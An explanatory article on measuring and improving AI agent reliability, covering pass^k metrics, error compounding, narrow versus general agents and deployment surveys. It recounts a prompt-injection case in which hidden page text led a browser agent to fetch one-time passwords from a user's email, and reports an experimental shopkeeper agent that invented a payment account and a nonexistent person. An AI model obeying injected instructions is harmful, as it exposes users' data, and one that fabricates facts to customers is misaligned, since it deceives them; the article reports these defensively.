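# Testing and Improving the Reliability of AI Agents Before and After Release

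## What an agent is and what makes it reliable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once software connects it to an order database, a payment system or a web browser, its text can trigger actions, and a mistake can send money to the wrong account or cancel the wrong booking. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Testing an agent's reliability, both before and after release, means finding out how often and how badly it goes wrong in the conditions where people will use it.

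NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent in much the same way. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a system with at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. The notice adds that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

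### Model, tools, loop and harness

Developers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and runs the loop that turns single replies into a course of action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

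*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call.

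A refund agent for an online shop, for example, is meant to look up an order, check the shop's policy and refund up to $100, and to pass anything else to a person. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model requests the order record, and the harness returns it, showing one $40 kettle delivered nine days ago. The model requests the policy on damaged goods, which allows refunds within 30 days. It then requests a $40 refund, the payment system confirms it, and the model writes to the customer. If the item had been a $250 coffee machine, the agent should have ended by handing the case to a person.

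In this sequence, the model only writes a request and the harness carries it out, so the shop can put the $100 limit in the model's instructions or in the refund tool's code. A limit in the instructions holds only when the model follows it. The tool's code can enforce the limit whatever the model requests, although a limit on each call would still allow two $90 refunds on the same order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, uses both arrangements. Its payment tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, while the airline's baggage allowances appear only in a written policy that the agent has to apply correctly.

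Every tool result goes back into the prompt, so an early mistake, such as a misread order number, can affect every later step. The harness also affects what text the model receives. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Codex shortens the history when a conversation nears a set length. A test result therefore describes a specific combination of model and harness. If a shop changes either one, it has a different agent, and the old result may no longer hold.

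### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the terms testers need. A task is one test case with a fixed starting state and stated success criteria. For the refund agent, a task might consist of a database holding the kettle order, a simulated customer who wants the money back, and the requirement that exactly one $40 refund to the original card exists at the end. A trial is one attempt at the task. Model outputs vary from run to run, so testers run several trials. They restore the starting state before each one so that a refund left over from an earlier trial doesn't change the test.

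The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A grader is the code, model or person that scores the trial. The program that runs the trials and adds up the scores is also called a harness, or evaluation harness, but it is not part of the agent.

An agent's transcript may not match the actual outcome. The refund agent may write that the money is on its way when the payment records show no refund. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using 507 tasks in retail, hospitality, car insurance and internal support desks. Their graders inspect the final state of the databases and fail a trial if any change is wrong, missing or extra. Many of the failed trials had ended cleanly after valid tool calls that changed records. A company that checked only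 for error messages, or only the agent's closing message, would have counted many of these trials as successes.

Checking only the outcome can miss a different kind of failure. In the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it files a return. An agent that skips this step can still leave the database in the correct final state and pass, even though the transcript would show the missing confirmation.

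### Reliability and average accuracy

Software engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. IEEE's *Software Reliability* defines it as the probability that software performs its required functions without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Lyu, in the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, identifies three parts of the definition that must be specified: failure, time and operating environment. A failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. Time can be measured in hours or in other units, such as transactions. The environment includes an operational profile, which lists what the software will have to do and how often.

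For the refund agent, a reliability figure could be the probability that it handles 100 requests in a row without a wrong refund, a wrong refusal or a missed handover, given the shop's usual mix of requests and its current order and payment systems. Average accuracy, the share of test tasks that the agent solves, is less specific because it isn't tied to a period of use. An accuracy of 99% also sounds better than it is. If each request independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of handling 100 without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a success rate of about 99.9% per request.

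An average also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose half of the test tasks involve gift cards, and the agent solves every ordinary task but only half of the gift-card ones, so it scores 75%. If 4% of the shop's real requests involve gift cards, the same agent succeeds on 98% of all real requests.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition can yet be applied to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, still use the IEEE definition for agents. The objection is strongest for an agent that browses the web freely. A shop can write down what its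 refund agent must never do and count the kinds of request that arrive, so the classical definition is at least a workable target for that agent.

Agents also fail differently from ordinary programs. A fault in a conventional program is there from the day the code is written, and a particular input or condition triggers it. An agent can succeed on a request and then fail on an identical one. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it, and repeated runs still produced different results. Server load and rounding in the arithmetic can be enough to change a result.

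Their answer is to measure four aspects of behaviour that recur across aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency: the same request under the same conditions gets the same result.
- Robustness: performance holds up when a customer rephrases a request or a tool times out.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Bounded harm, which they call safety: the failures that do occur stay small.

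None of these makes an agent good at its job. For example, a refund agent that turned down every customer would be perfectly consistent. Accuracy doesn't guarantee them either. An agent that is always right is also consistent, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, but two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can behave very differently.

### Two agents that both score 75%

Suppose a test suite has 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 75 and fails the other 25. Agent B has a 75% chance of solving each task on each attempt. After one run through the suite, both score about 75%, so we can't tell them apart by their scores.

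After three runs, Agent A has solved 75 tasks all three times. Agent B has solved about 42 tasks every time, because its chance of solving a given task in all three runs is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. But B has solved nearly every task at least once, since its chance of failing a given task all three times is under 2%.

Pass@k, which came into use for code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* trials succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work such as customer service. Testers average both measures over the tasks in a suite.

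| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one trial | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 75% | 98% |
| pass^3 | 75% | 42% |
| pass@10 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 75% | 6% |

Anthropic says that by the tenth trial, pass@k is close to 100% and pass^k is close to zero. That fairly describes agent B, but agent A's figures stay the same however many trials are run. An average of 75% is compatible with any pass^3 from 42% to 75%, so testers can't work out pass^k from a suite's average score and have to repeat the tasks.

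To estimate pass^k from *n* trials of a task with *c* successes, Yao and colleagues take every possible group of *k* trials and count the share in which all succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Five trials form ten possible groups of three. If four of the trials succeed, four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups of *k* in which every trial failed.

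Real agents fall between A and B. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success in one trial | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

An agent built like B with Opus 5's average would have a pass^20 of about 0.03%. Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks on every attempt, so it is much closer to A. Kimi-K3's average success is 9 points lower than Opus 5's, and its pass^20 is 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so on about 78% of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

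Agents with nearly equal average scores can also differ in how consistently they succeed. In *GRADUS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% on *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, and a model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning averaged 89%. On pass^3, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% and the other model scored 78%.

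A and B are equally likely to fail on a randomly chosen request, but the shop can do more about A's failures. It might find that all 25 failed tasks involve gift cards, and send gift-card orders to a person. B's failures have no such pattern. B also treats customers unequally, like the airline agent in an example from Rabanser and colleagues that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two.

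### Who checks the work

Agent B's one advantage is that three attempts will include a correct answer on 98% of tasks, while A will never solve the 25 tasks it fails, however often it tries. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer and discard the others without consequences. A programmer with good automatic tests can often do this, and pass@k is then the useful measure. The shop can't if its agent pays refunds directly. Each test trial starts from a restored database, but a real refund changes the account, so a second attempt starts with the money already paid out. For an agent that acts without review, pass^k is closer to what customers will experience.

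The same failure rate can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools whose output a person approves before it takes effect from systems whose output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unfit to run alone.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If nobody checks its work, 50 results a day are wrong. If a clerk reviews each proposed action before it happens and catches 90% of the errors, five a day get through. Without the clerk, the agent would have to cut its failure rate from 5% to 0.5% to do as well.

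The clerk's catch rate of nine in ten errors is an assumption, and the actual rate depends on what the clerk sees. A clerk who has the order, the policy and the proposed payment on one screen can spot a wrong amount, but one who reads only the agent's reply will miss the normal-looking failures that Li and colleagues found. Review also takes time, and if it takes as long as handling the request, the agent saves no time.

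Many organisations have people supervise their agents. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's output, and 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These percentages are a rough guide, because the respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and the models have since changed. They still suggest caution about success stories from that period, because where a person approved each action, a good record does not show how the agent would have performed alone.

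The refund agent decides refunds of up to $100 on its own, and a person decides larger ones. The limit caps the cost of one wrong refund, but 50 of them in a day could still cost the shop up to $5,000. The limit also doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses.

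## Why a narrower job can make an agent more reliable, and when it does not

The refund agent's $100 limit is one way to make an agent's job narrower. Developers use the word "narrow" for at least three different things:

- A bounded task: the agent accepts one kind of request, and it is clear when the work is finished.
- Restricted access: the agent has only the tools and permissions that its job needs.
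- A specialised system: developers have built the harness, or trained the model, for one kind of work.

The refund agent has a narrow task and limited access, but it can run on the same general model that writes code elsewhere. A model trained to navigate web pages is specialised, but a user can send it to any site with any goal. The number of tools an agent has is also a poor measure of its access. With only a command line, an agent can delete files, install programs and send data to strangers.

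### How a narrow job helps

A narrower task usually takes fewer steps, so the agent has fewer chances to make an error. The kettle refund took three tool calls, while a request to sort out everything a customer bought this year could take dozens.

Restricting an agent's access removes wrong choices. For example, an agent with no tool for cancelling orders can't cancel one by mistake. But removing tools can also cause failures. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, found that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, often blocked their agent when it searched the web through a browser, so they gave it a separate search tool. Similarly, a refund agent without access to delivery records would have to guess whether a missing parcel ever arrived.

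A narrow task is easier to test. Suppose the shop recognises five reasons for a return and two payment methods, and a request can fall inside or outside the 30 days and above or below $100. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations, and the shop can test each one many times. Nobody could write a comparable list for an agent that takes any request on any website. The shop's list still won't cover every way customers phrase their requests. Better coverage helps the shop find failures before customers do, but the agent improves only if the shop then fixes them.

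Refunds are also easy to check, since payment records show whether one $40 refund went to the right card. Checkable results also help developers train models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Narrowing a job doesn't bring these benefits if the result can't be checked, as when an agent judges whether a complaint is sincere.

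Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do whatever the cause of the failure, including an attack. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Perplexity's AI browser to summarise the page, it followed the hidden instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Vardanyan argues for specialised tools with limits set in code, because defences that try to detect such attacks make them less likely but don't rule them out. A browser agent from a company Vardanyan founded scored about 85% on 53 browser challenges, but that result doesn't test the claim. The reasoning still holds, because an agent with no access to an email account can't leak its contents.

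### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, steps succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Under these assumptions, cutting a task from 100 steps to 10 helps about as much as making errors ten times rarer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to task length. If the chance of failure per unit of length is constant, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent above has a half-life of 69 steps and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 22 steps. Under Ord's model, the length for 80% success should be about a third of the half-life for every agent.

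METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the data to test this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) plotted agents' success against the time human experts need for each task. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the fitted curve predicts 50% success. Human working time is a measure of a task's difficulty, and the agent may finish much faster. The 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, rather than the third that Ord's model predicts. Agents failed more often on short tasks than the model predicts, and their success fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

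Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average success is 90% at 10 steps, the same as before, but 52% at 100 steps instead of 37%. Average success falls more slowly even though the failure rate never changes within any task.

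### Recovery and repeated mistakes

The multiplication also assumes that the agent can't repair a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, a 1% error rate per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted much better after a mistake, while an older one repeated the same failed action. Agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback.

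The refund agent can therefore recover from a mistyped order number, because the lookup returns an error. If a customer has two orders and the agent opens the wrong one, the lookup succeeds and no error prompts the agent to look again. The shop can add its own checks, such as whether the refunded item matches the one in the complaint. Such checks are easier to add in a narrow job, where the shop knows what a correct action looks like.

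Repeated attempts at a task aren't independent either, so retrying helps less than it would if they were. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a wider count of METR's data, in which all the runs of a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

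Long tasks may also lower the success rate of each step. Zhao ran four experiments with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When the task had twice as many steps, accuracy on the steps it shared with the shorter version fell in all four experiments. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop, which suggests that agents should be given only relevant material. The refund agent needs the record of one order, and a customer's full purchase history could make it worse at reading that record.

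### How long a task current models can complete

The time horizons METR measures have grown so fast that its older tasks became too short, and in May 2026 METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

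Task lengths are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which describes the position in October 2026, puts the leading 80% horizons at three to four hours and the leading 50% horizons at 16 hours or more. It also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

A person can handle a refund in minutes, far below any of these horizons, but that doesn't show that an agent will handle refunds reliably. Even 80% success would be poor for a shop, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Its main suite is also mostly software work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that reads order records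 through a tool may be much more reliable than one that has to find them on a web page.

The benefit of shortening a task also depends on its original length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. If the pattern holds for other work, cutting a five-hour job to 30 minutes should help far more than cutting a 30-minute job to three minutes.

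### Specialised systems against general ones

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) compares a specialised system with two general coding assistants, Roo and Cline, at turning flow charts of business processes into working agents. The specialised system, built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, follows a fixed procedure. It splits the chart into steps, writes and tests a tool for each, and assembles the tools and instructions into an agent. Roo and Cline received the same charts and ran on the same model, but chose their own approach. The researchers collected ten working agents from each system for each of ten processes, then ran all 300 on 30,543 test cases covering every path through the charts.

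| Result for the finished agents | Specialised system | Cline | Roo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call errors per run | 1.27 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
| Runs with exactly the right tool calls | 57.69% | 48.62% | 38.11% |
| Runs judged to follow the process | 54.68% | 51.57% | 42.43% |

The specialised system's agents made 60% fewer errors than Cline's, yet the share of runs that followed the process was only 3 points higher. Most of the difference came from the number of errors in each faulty run, which works out at an average of about 3.0 for the specialised system and 6.2 for Cline. Having fewer errors in a faulty run helps little when a single skipped step spoils the result, as when a refund agent pays without checking the policy. Agents that follow the process 55% of the time aren't fit to run unattended, even if they do better than the alternatives.

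The conditions also favoured the specialised system. Borman and colleagues wrote the ten processes themselves and did not tune the general assistants, although early trials had suggested that extra constraints made those assistants worse. The inputs fully determined the correct path in every process, and they acknowledge that a fixed program could have done the work. For work this regular, a fixed program may be the most reliable choice.

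Soni and colleagues found the opposite with OpenHands-Versa, a general agent that can write and run code, browse and search the web, and read many kinds of file. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51.16% of the tasks in *GAIA* (a test of general assistants), 34.43% in a test of repairing visual software, and 33.14% in a simulated software company. It beat the best earlier published results they compared it with by 1.3, 9.1 and 6.9 percentage points, respectively.

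The comparison set a new agent against other teams' published scores, so part of its lead may come from using a newer model. Some of the rivals were only loosely specialised. On *GAIA*, they were teams of agents built for general assistance. The scores also date from 2025. If the length of task agents can complete has doubled about every four months since then, it has grown more than tenfold, and the scores are weak evidence of what a general agent can do now.

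More recent evidence also favours general models over specially trained ones. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,513 tasks from the systems Ant Group uses to investigate risky merchants, products and payments. Gemini 3 Pro solved 49.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 48.7%. Of five models specially trained to operate screens, three solved none and one solved 1.4%.

The fifth, BU-30B, solved 32.4%. Its developers had trained it on data from a browser-automation framework called Browser Use, and the test used that framework's prompt. Chen and colleagues suspected that the familiar prompt was helping, so they tried a shorter one:

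| Model | Usual prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, the general model that BU-30B started from | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| BU-30B, after special training | 32.4% | 15.9% |

The training raised the model's score by 8 points under the familiar prompt and lowered it by 6 under the other. This is only one model, and the other screen models scored too close to zero to show whether a new prompt would have hurt them. Still, the result suggests a risk in training a model for one harness and later changing the instructions.

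Specialized training can help when it matches the job. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by having it attempt tasks in the RiskWebWorld environment. Its success rate rose from 20.2% to 36.4% with the usual prompt and from 17.5% to 32.3% with the shorter one.

Success also depended on the task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 69.8% of the customs checks, which named the website to use, but 39.1% of the payment checks, which required it to explore several unfamiliar sites. The gap is consistent with a narrower task helping even when the model stays the same, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

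### Splitting a broad job among several agents

Many companies try to get the benefits of narrow agents on a broad job by giving each agent one step and sometimes having one agent check another (Kahn, 2025, *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*). For example, a shop could have one agent read the complaint, another apply the policy and a third make the payment.

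Splitting a job among agents doesn't by itself stop errors from compounding. Ten agents that each complete ten steps still have to get 100 steps right, so at 99% per step they all succeed 37% of the time. If each of the nine handovers also works 99% of the time, the figure drops to 33%. Checks between the stages can help much more. Suppose a program detects every failed stage and allows one fresh attempt. Each stage then succeeds 99.1% of the time, and the whole job 91%. This assumes that the check is perfect, that the program can undo a failed stage, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. METR's repeated runs give reason to doubt that independence. The improvement also doesn't require several agents, because one agent working through the same ten checks would do equally well.

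Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the idea at Google and MIT. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, keeping tools, instructions and total computation the same. The teams ranged from agents working separately to agents under a coordinator. These are the average scores on five of the six benchmarks:

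| Type of work | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, agents working separately gained 2% and teams with a coordinator lost 19%. Across all six benchmarks and all team types, the average change was −0.3%.

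Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings, and a coordinator combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. Kim and colleagues describe a team of agents in which one looked up a recipe, one checked the inventory and one crafted the item, although a lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents spent much of their limited computation on messages to each other.

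A refund is closer to the Minecraft case. The answer to the policy question depends on the order record, and the payment depends on that answer, so little can happen in parallel.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. The exact threshold is less certain than the broader pattern that teams help less when a single agent is already strong, which held up best in their statistical checks. They also estimated that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. Those figures come from an analysis of extra work in the transcripts. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error amplification didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other factors.

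The computation budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens, or word fragments, per trial. A company willing to pay for more might do better with a team. The teams also had the same tools as the single agent, so the study tests the division of labour but provides little evidence about restricting agents' access to tools.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) restricted their agents in *Economy of Minds*. The agents bid for the right to take the next step, and the researchers copied those that earned rewards and replaced those that went bankrupt. On financial questions, a team whose members each had one tool scored 60%, against 45% for a single agent with all the tools. On mathematics problems, the best team scored 57.0% and the single agent 51.9%, but the teams averaged only 43.9% over repeated runs. A developer could train several teams and keep the best, but would need to retest it on new tasks, because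 the top score among several runs is partly luck.

A shop may still want to split the refund job for security. If the agent that reads customers' messages has no access to payments, an instruction hidden in a message can't trigger a refund directly. The agent that issues refunds still needs its own checks, because the hidden instruction could lead the first agent to request one.

### The case for general agents

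The best argument for general agents is that better models weaken several reasons for narrowing the job. These models recover from more of their mistakes and can handle longer tasks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, moving from a 30-billion-parameter model to a 235-billion-parameter model in the same family raised success from 24.2% to 47.1%, a far larger gain than BU-30B got from special training. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent does well enough on a task, and more tasks reach that point as single agents improve. A company that builds an elaborate system around one model's weaknesses may still be maintaining it after those weaknesses have gone.

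General agents also handle requests that span more than one job better. A customer who wants a refund for a kettle and a new delivery address for a toaster can settle both in one conversation. With narrow agents, the shop has to route the two requests correctly and maintain several test suites.

However, progress is less clear on tasks where results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Restricting access is also still useful with better models, because an attacker who deceives an agent can do more damage if the agent controls the whole payment system than if it has a $100 limit. The shop can use the strongest general model available and still give it a narrow task and three tools.

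How narrow an agent's job should be depends partly on the cost of handling the cases it turns away. Suppose a shop's narrow refund agent resolves 600 of 1,000 requests, gets 1% of those wrong and passes the other 400 to staff. A broader agent resolves 950, gets 2% wrong and passes on 50. The narrow agent makes 6 errors and the broader one 19. If staff make no mistakes, the narrow agent avoids 13 errors but adds 350 handovers, so it is the better choice only if an error costs more than about 27 times as much as a handover.

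## How narrow and open-ended agents have fared in use

Most companies that used an agent in 2025 gave it a narrow job. Pan and colleagues, who found in their survey that people still checked most agents' output, also asked teams how they had built their agents. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 14 had an agent in full production and six were running a pilot.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the developers had set the order of the agent's work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance, for example, looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It works out how to complete each stage, but always follows that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and works in a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes do no harm. Its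 changes reach the real system only after they pass automatic checks.

The survey found similar caution. Among the agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The kettle refund, with its three tool calls, would fit within both limits. When Pan and colleagues also counted prototypes and research systems, they found more agents that ran for dozens of steps or had no limit.

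These percentages come from small groups because every survey question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about evaluation, of whom 74% relied on human checking. Even in a random sample, chance alone could shift the figure for steps by about 12 points either way and the one for human checking by about 15.

### How teams limited the damage

The interviewed teams restricted what their agents could do in several ways:

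- Read-only access: six teams let the agent look at systems but not change them. One such agent diagnoses outages and proposes a fix, and an engineer carries it out.
- Sandboxes: three teams kept the agent in a separate or simulated environment.
- Wrapper interfaces: one team built its own layer between the agent and the live tools, so the agent can use only the functions in that layer.
- The user's own permissions: one team gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. The team found this hard to enforce, because the agent could get around the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

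Many teams also released their agents to colleagues first, because an error inside the company does less harm and someone is nearby to correct it. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. With read-only access, the refund agent would look up the order and draft a refund for a clerk to issue.

Teams had less to say about how well the agents worked. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams said collecting and labelling data had taken months. Others had clients who each needed a different test. Feedback could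 also be slow. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may be noticed only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money.

The study therefore shows which limits teams chose, but not how much those limits improved reliability. A bounded job doesn't guarantee reliability. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as support agents for a simulated online shop selling computer parts. People with customer-support experience wrote the 150 tasks. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them.

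Some failures looked like ordinary customer service. In one task, a customer asked about two graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with a space, got no results and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that failures like these explain why companies stop their agents after ten steps. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of steps, so their test can't show whether shorter runs would have gone better. Their tasks also ranged from counting a month's refunds to working out which parts fit together, a much broader job than the refund agent's. The models they tested are now a year old, and newer ones would probably fail less often.

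### Whether the limits have loosened

The tools that developers install for their agents give some evidence of what has changed since. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute counted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Stein separated narrow-purpose tools, such as one that reads data from a single service, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a web browser or runs any code. Stein also separated tools that can change something from those that only read or analyse.

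| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | 86% | 55% |
| General-purpose | 14% | 45% |
| Reads or analyses only | 64% | 35% |
| Can change something | 36% | 65% |

Developers publish mostly narrow tools, but general-purpose tools make up a far larger share of downloads than of published tools. The general-purpose share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the 16 months, and the share of tools that can change something rose from 27% to 65%. The two trends are linked, because 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can change something. Packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

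These figures suggest that agents are getting wider access, but they don't show that companies have relaxed their supervision. A developer may download a tool and never use it on a live system. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and about 90% of those downloads were for software and IT work. A language model did the sorting, and human experts agreed with its narrow or general label 72% of the time.

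A company can closely control an agent that has a general tool, for example by giving it a browser but requiring approval before every purchase. A tool that only sends cryptocurrency is narrow by Stein's definition, but one wrong call could permanently lose money.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

The most detailed public records of open-ended agents come from experiments. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices, reorder, answer customers and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes and chat with employees. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, acted as its wholesaler and restocked the shop.

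The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees talked it into discounts and free items. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced it would end discount codes but offered them again within days.

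One failure had little to do with running a shop. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Someone writing tests for a shop agent would probably include wrong prices and missing stock, but would be unlikely to anticipate a failure like this.

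Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, received a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a tool for collecting payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. Anthropic also added two agents, a "CEO" to supervise Claudius and another to design and sell branded merchandise.

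| Problem in the first phase | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
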